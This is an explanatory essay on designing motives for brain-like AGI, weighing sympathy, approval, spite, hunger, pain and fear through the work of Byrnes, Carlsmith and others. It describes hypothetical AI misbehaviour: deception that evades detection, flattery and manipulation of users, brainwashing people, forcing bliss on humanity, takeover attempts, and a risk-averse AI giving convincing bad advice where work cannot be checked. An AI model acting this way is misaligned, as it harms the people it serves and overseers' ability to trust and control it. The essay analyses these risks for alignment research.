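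Byrnes argues that an AGI without spite could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims, using ordinary planning. He is more concerned that it would misunderstand people. In his theory, we recognise what others feel partly by briefly feeling it ourselves, so leaving out a major emotion might damage the mechanism behind sympathy. An AGI may therefore need a very weak form of spite, perhaps only during training, unless engineers find another way to label human feelings.

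He would leave out several other social drives, including those behind play, loneliness, lust and the wish to be feared. Some people say that an AGI must love humanity, and he replies that the engineering behind companionate love probably isn't very different from that behind Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

### Why sympathy alone worries him

Sympathy Reward makes an agent want other people to feel pleasure. A powerful machine with no other motive might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, because that produces more pleasure than letting them live as they like. Or it might kill everyone and fill the universe with hedonium, a hypothetical material arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes calls this "bliss-maxxing". He grants that it isn't the worst future, but most people would hate it.

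People with strong sympathy don't usually drug their friends by force. Byrnes attributes this restraint to Approval Reward, which leads people to take pride in following social norms and respecting what others want. It makes them consider what kind of person they are being now, as well as what results they might achieve. But wanting approval can turn into wanting status. A superintelligence that wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

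So the two rewards have to be balanced. Too strong a sympathy reward would make the machine force bliss on everyone, while too weak a one would have no effect. Byrnes reasons that some setting in between should let sympathy matter without overriding everything else, but he admits that nobody knows what that setting is. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the setting would stay safe as the machine gained power. A weak preference for bliss might do no harm in a machine that can only talk, but great harm in one that can slowly change a society's norms.

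### Moving a human drive into a machine

Human social drives normally develop in someone with a human body who grows up among people and thinks at human speed. An AGI would develop under different conditions, so the same drives might produce different behaviour.

For example, an AGI might sympathise with the wrong things. Byrnes thinks people have detectors for ways of walking and soft touch, as well as for faces and voices. Together these reliably pick out family members and ignore bacteria, but people disagree about flies. An AGI with badly adjusted detectors might be indifferent to people, or divert resources from them to the welfare of teddy bears. Even good detectors might not be enough, because an AGI could learn to avoid empathising when it is unpleasant, as people sometimes do.

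Byrnes leans towards making an AGI care about people specifically and relying on people's concern for animals to protect them. He thinks most people want animals treated well when it requires no sacrifice, but it often does, so this is a weak safeguard.

His second doubt is about power. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence might think of lies that nobody could detect, and fear of exposure wouldn't deter it from telling them. People with unchecked power often behave badly, though Byrnes notes that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble despite holding plenty of power in Singapore for 30 years. On reflection, Byrnes thinks his honesty has more to do with pride, since he worries about getting caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie. He concludes that this pride could survive a large difference in power, but only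 in a machine with the right set-up.

Byrnes describes two ways someone might come to be proud of knowing about wine. Bob's friends might admire wine experts, or Bob might love wine, come to admire others who love it, and then want to be like them. An AGI that learned honesty in the first way might find that seeming honest brings just as much approval as being honest, so Byrnes prefers the second. He would give the AGI an innate dislike of confusion and delight in understanding. These drives are useful for learning, and he hopes that, combined with Approval Reward, they would also help make the AGI honest by making it proud of finding the truth and sharing it.

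Byrnes calls the result a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" and proposes that it advise people on how to survive the arrival of superintelligence. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but every alternative he can think of seems worse. He also admits that the proposed temperament is a lot like his own and that he may like it partly for that reason. This possible bias is a good reason to look for evidence beyond his introspection, and he plans to study how innate differences produce different adult personalities.

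How to program these drives is also unsolved. An AGI could watch videos of people until it formed concepts of their emotions, and programmers could then find those concepts inside it and attach rewards to them. Videos might be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would require live people who react to the AGI's actions. Programmers would also have to decide whether to ever stop correcting the AGI's sense of good and bad. If they never stop, new technology may create situations where the corrections no longer match the programmers' intentions. If they do stop, the AGI's understanding will keep changing, and the old corrections may come to mean something else. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but leans towards continuing the corrections.

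### Inferring and screening human rewards

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes something similar on a larger scale. Neuroscientists would work out the human reward functions and give AI systems the useful ones, leaving out those that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. Marblestone, a co-author, also argues in *Asterisk* that some of the most relevant insights about alignment will come from learning how the brain's steering system trains the rest of the brain.

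One way to infer a reward is from dopamine neurons, which seem to signal prediction errors like those in Gershman's model. Rearranging the formula for the error gives

reward = prediction error + (estimate for this state) − γ × (estimate for the next state)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the neurons signal an error of 0.3, the current estimate is 0.5, the next estimate is 0.6, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward is then 0.3 + 0.5 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 0.26. In practice, researchers would have to know the estimates, and different dopamine neurons carry different signals that depend on the animal's state.

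Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's rewards from their behaviour, but different rewards can explain the same act. A donation to charity might come from sympathy or from a wish to look generous. The method also works only for small problems so far, and it relies on doubtful assumptions about how rational people are.

A third method is to train artificial networks on various tasks and check which ones come to resemble the brain. But networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted brain responses to English podcasts equally well. The resemblance therefore doesn't reveal what the brain is trying to achieve. Scores for how closely artificial vision systems match the brain have also hardly improved in six years.

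Screening would be difficult even if the inference succeeded, because it isn't obvious which behaviours a drive causes, and the same drive can cause both good and bad ones. If Byrnes is right, Approval Reward contributes to both honesty and flattery. Deleting it to prevent sycophancy would also remove the best source he knows of for pride in honesty. In cases like this, the developer has to alter the drive, which requires understanding it much better than deleting it would.

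*NeuroAI for AI Safety* also sees value in drives like hunger because they switch off once satisfied. A machine that got less and less reward from each extra paperclip would have less reason to turn the whole world into paperclips. But a machine that was satisfied with a thousand paperclips might still seize power to make sure nobody ever took them away.

### Do safe motives have to be human?

Carlsmith doubts that an AI needs human-like motives to be safe. He is replying to Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of alien drives, and that a powerful AI with such drives will destroy what people value. He agrees that alien drives would be disastrous in a machine that pursued its own long-term goals with all its strength, but human-like motives with small flaws could be too. Even with perfect values, such a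 machine would probably take over, because it could then do more good.

So Carlsmith wants AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue. That depends mostly on what the AI is willing to do, and less on which future it prefers. An AI that refuses to lie won't make a statement it judges to be a lie, even if one lie now would prevent five later. Its reasons for refusing may be strange, as long as it refuses in every dangerous situation it actually meets. Carlsmith compares this to software that recognises cats in an odd way and sometimes makes mistakes no person would make, but is still reliable enough to use.

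In Carlsmith's account, whether an AI goes rogue also depends on how satisfied it is with its legitimate options, how much it wants power, and how much it fears a failed attempt. Developers can therefore make up for imperfect motives by limiting what the AI can do. But alien motives make it harder to predict what the AI will do in a new situation, and an AI that refuses to lie may find a way to seize power without lying. Carlsmith thinks relying on alien motives to restrain machines smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people make later ones safe.

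Carlsmith and Byrnes agree that safety requires motives about how to act as well as what to achieve. Byrnes thinks that in a brain-like AGI, motives about how to act can only come from something like Approval Reward. He argues that a machine rewarded for pleasing its user will flatter the user in the short run and manipulate them in the long run. Carlsmith is reassured by how well current models follow instructions, but Byrnes considers this irrelevant to brain-like AGI.

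A reader of Byrnes's post suggested replacing the social drives with a nonhuman one, risk aversion, and recommended a report on it by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. If an AI's satisfaction with w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), $500 gives it a satisfaction of 0.993, and all the money in the world gives it almost exactly 1. A takeover attempt with a 50% chance of success then gives an expected satisfaction of only 0.5, so the AI would rather take $500 for honest work.

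Byrnes objects that this fails when people can't check the work. Suppose they ask how to stop a rival company's rogue AI. Bad advice that sounds good is certain to earn the $500, which is worth 0.993. Honest advice that people accept and pay for only 40% of the time is worth about 0.4, which is less than rebelling. A risk-averse AI does best here by giving the bad advice. The idea looks better for work that people can check before they pay.

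### Copy, alter, omit or replace

Copying a human drive lets developers use what people already know about how it goes wrong, but the drive may not suit a machine. Altering it could fix this if developers understand the drive well enough to predict the effects. Omitting the drive takes the least work and makes the most sense when it only protects a human body. Replacing it with a nonhuman drive gives developers the most freedom, but they would have no human experience to help them foresee the dangers.

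The choices about the social drives and the wish to understand follow Byrnes, while those about hunger, pain and fear are inferences from the evidence about people and machines.

| Drive | Choice | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wish to understand | Copy, and keep it after early training | May lead to pride in honesty | Doesn't make the AGI care about anyone without social drives |
| Sympathy | Alter its strength and whom it covers | Makes human welfare matter to the AGI | Could lead to forced bliss |
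| Wish for approval | Alter it by choosing whose approval counts and linking it to honesty | May make the AGI respect norms and people's wishes | Could lead to flattery or brainwashing |
| Spite, in both its forms | Omit, or keep a trace during training | Sympathy and planning can deal with bullies | The AGI may misread people's feelings |
| Play, lust, loneliness and the wish to be feared | Omit | No clear benefit for safety | Unknown effects on the drives that remain |
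| Hunger | Omit, but consider copying the way it switches off | A computer doesn't eat | A satisfied machine may still seize power to stay satisfied |
| Pain | Replace with a damage signal | Protects a robot without suffering like a person's | The AGI may ignore a signal that carries no penalty |
| Fear | Replace with an aversion to risky gambles | Makes a failed takeover less attractive | Can favour safe flattery over honest advice |
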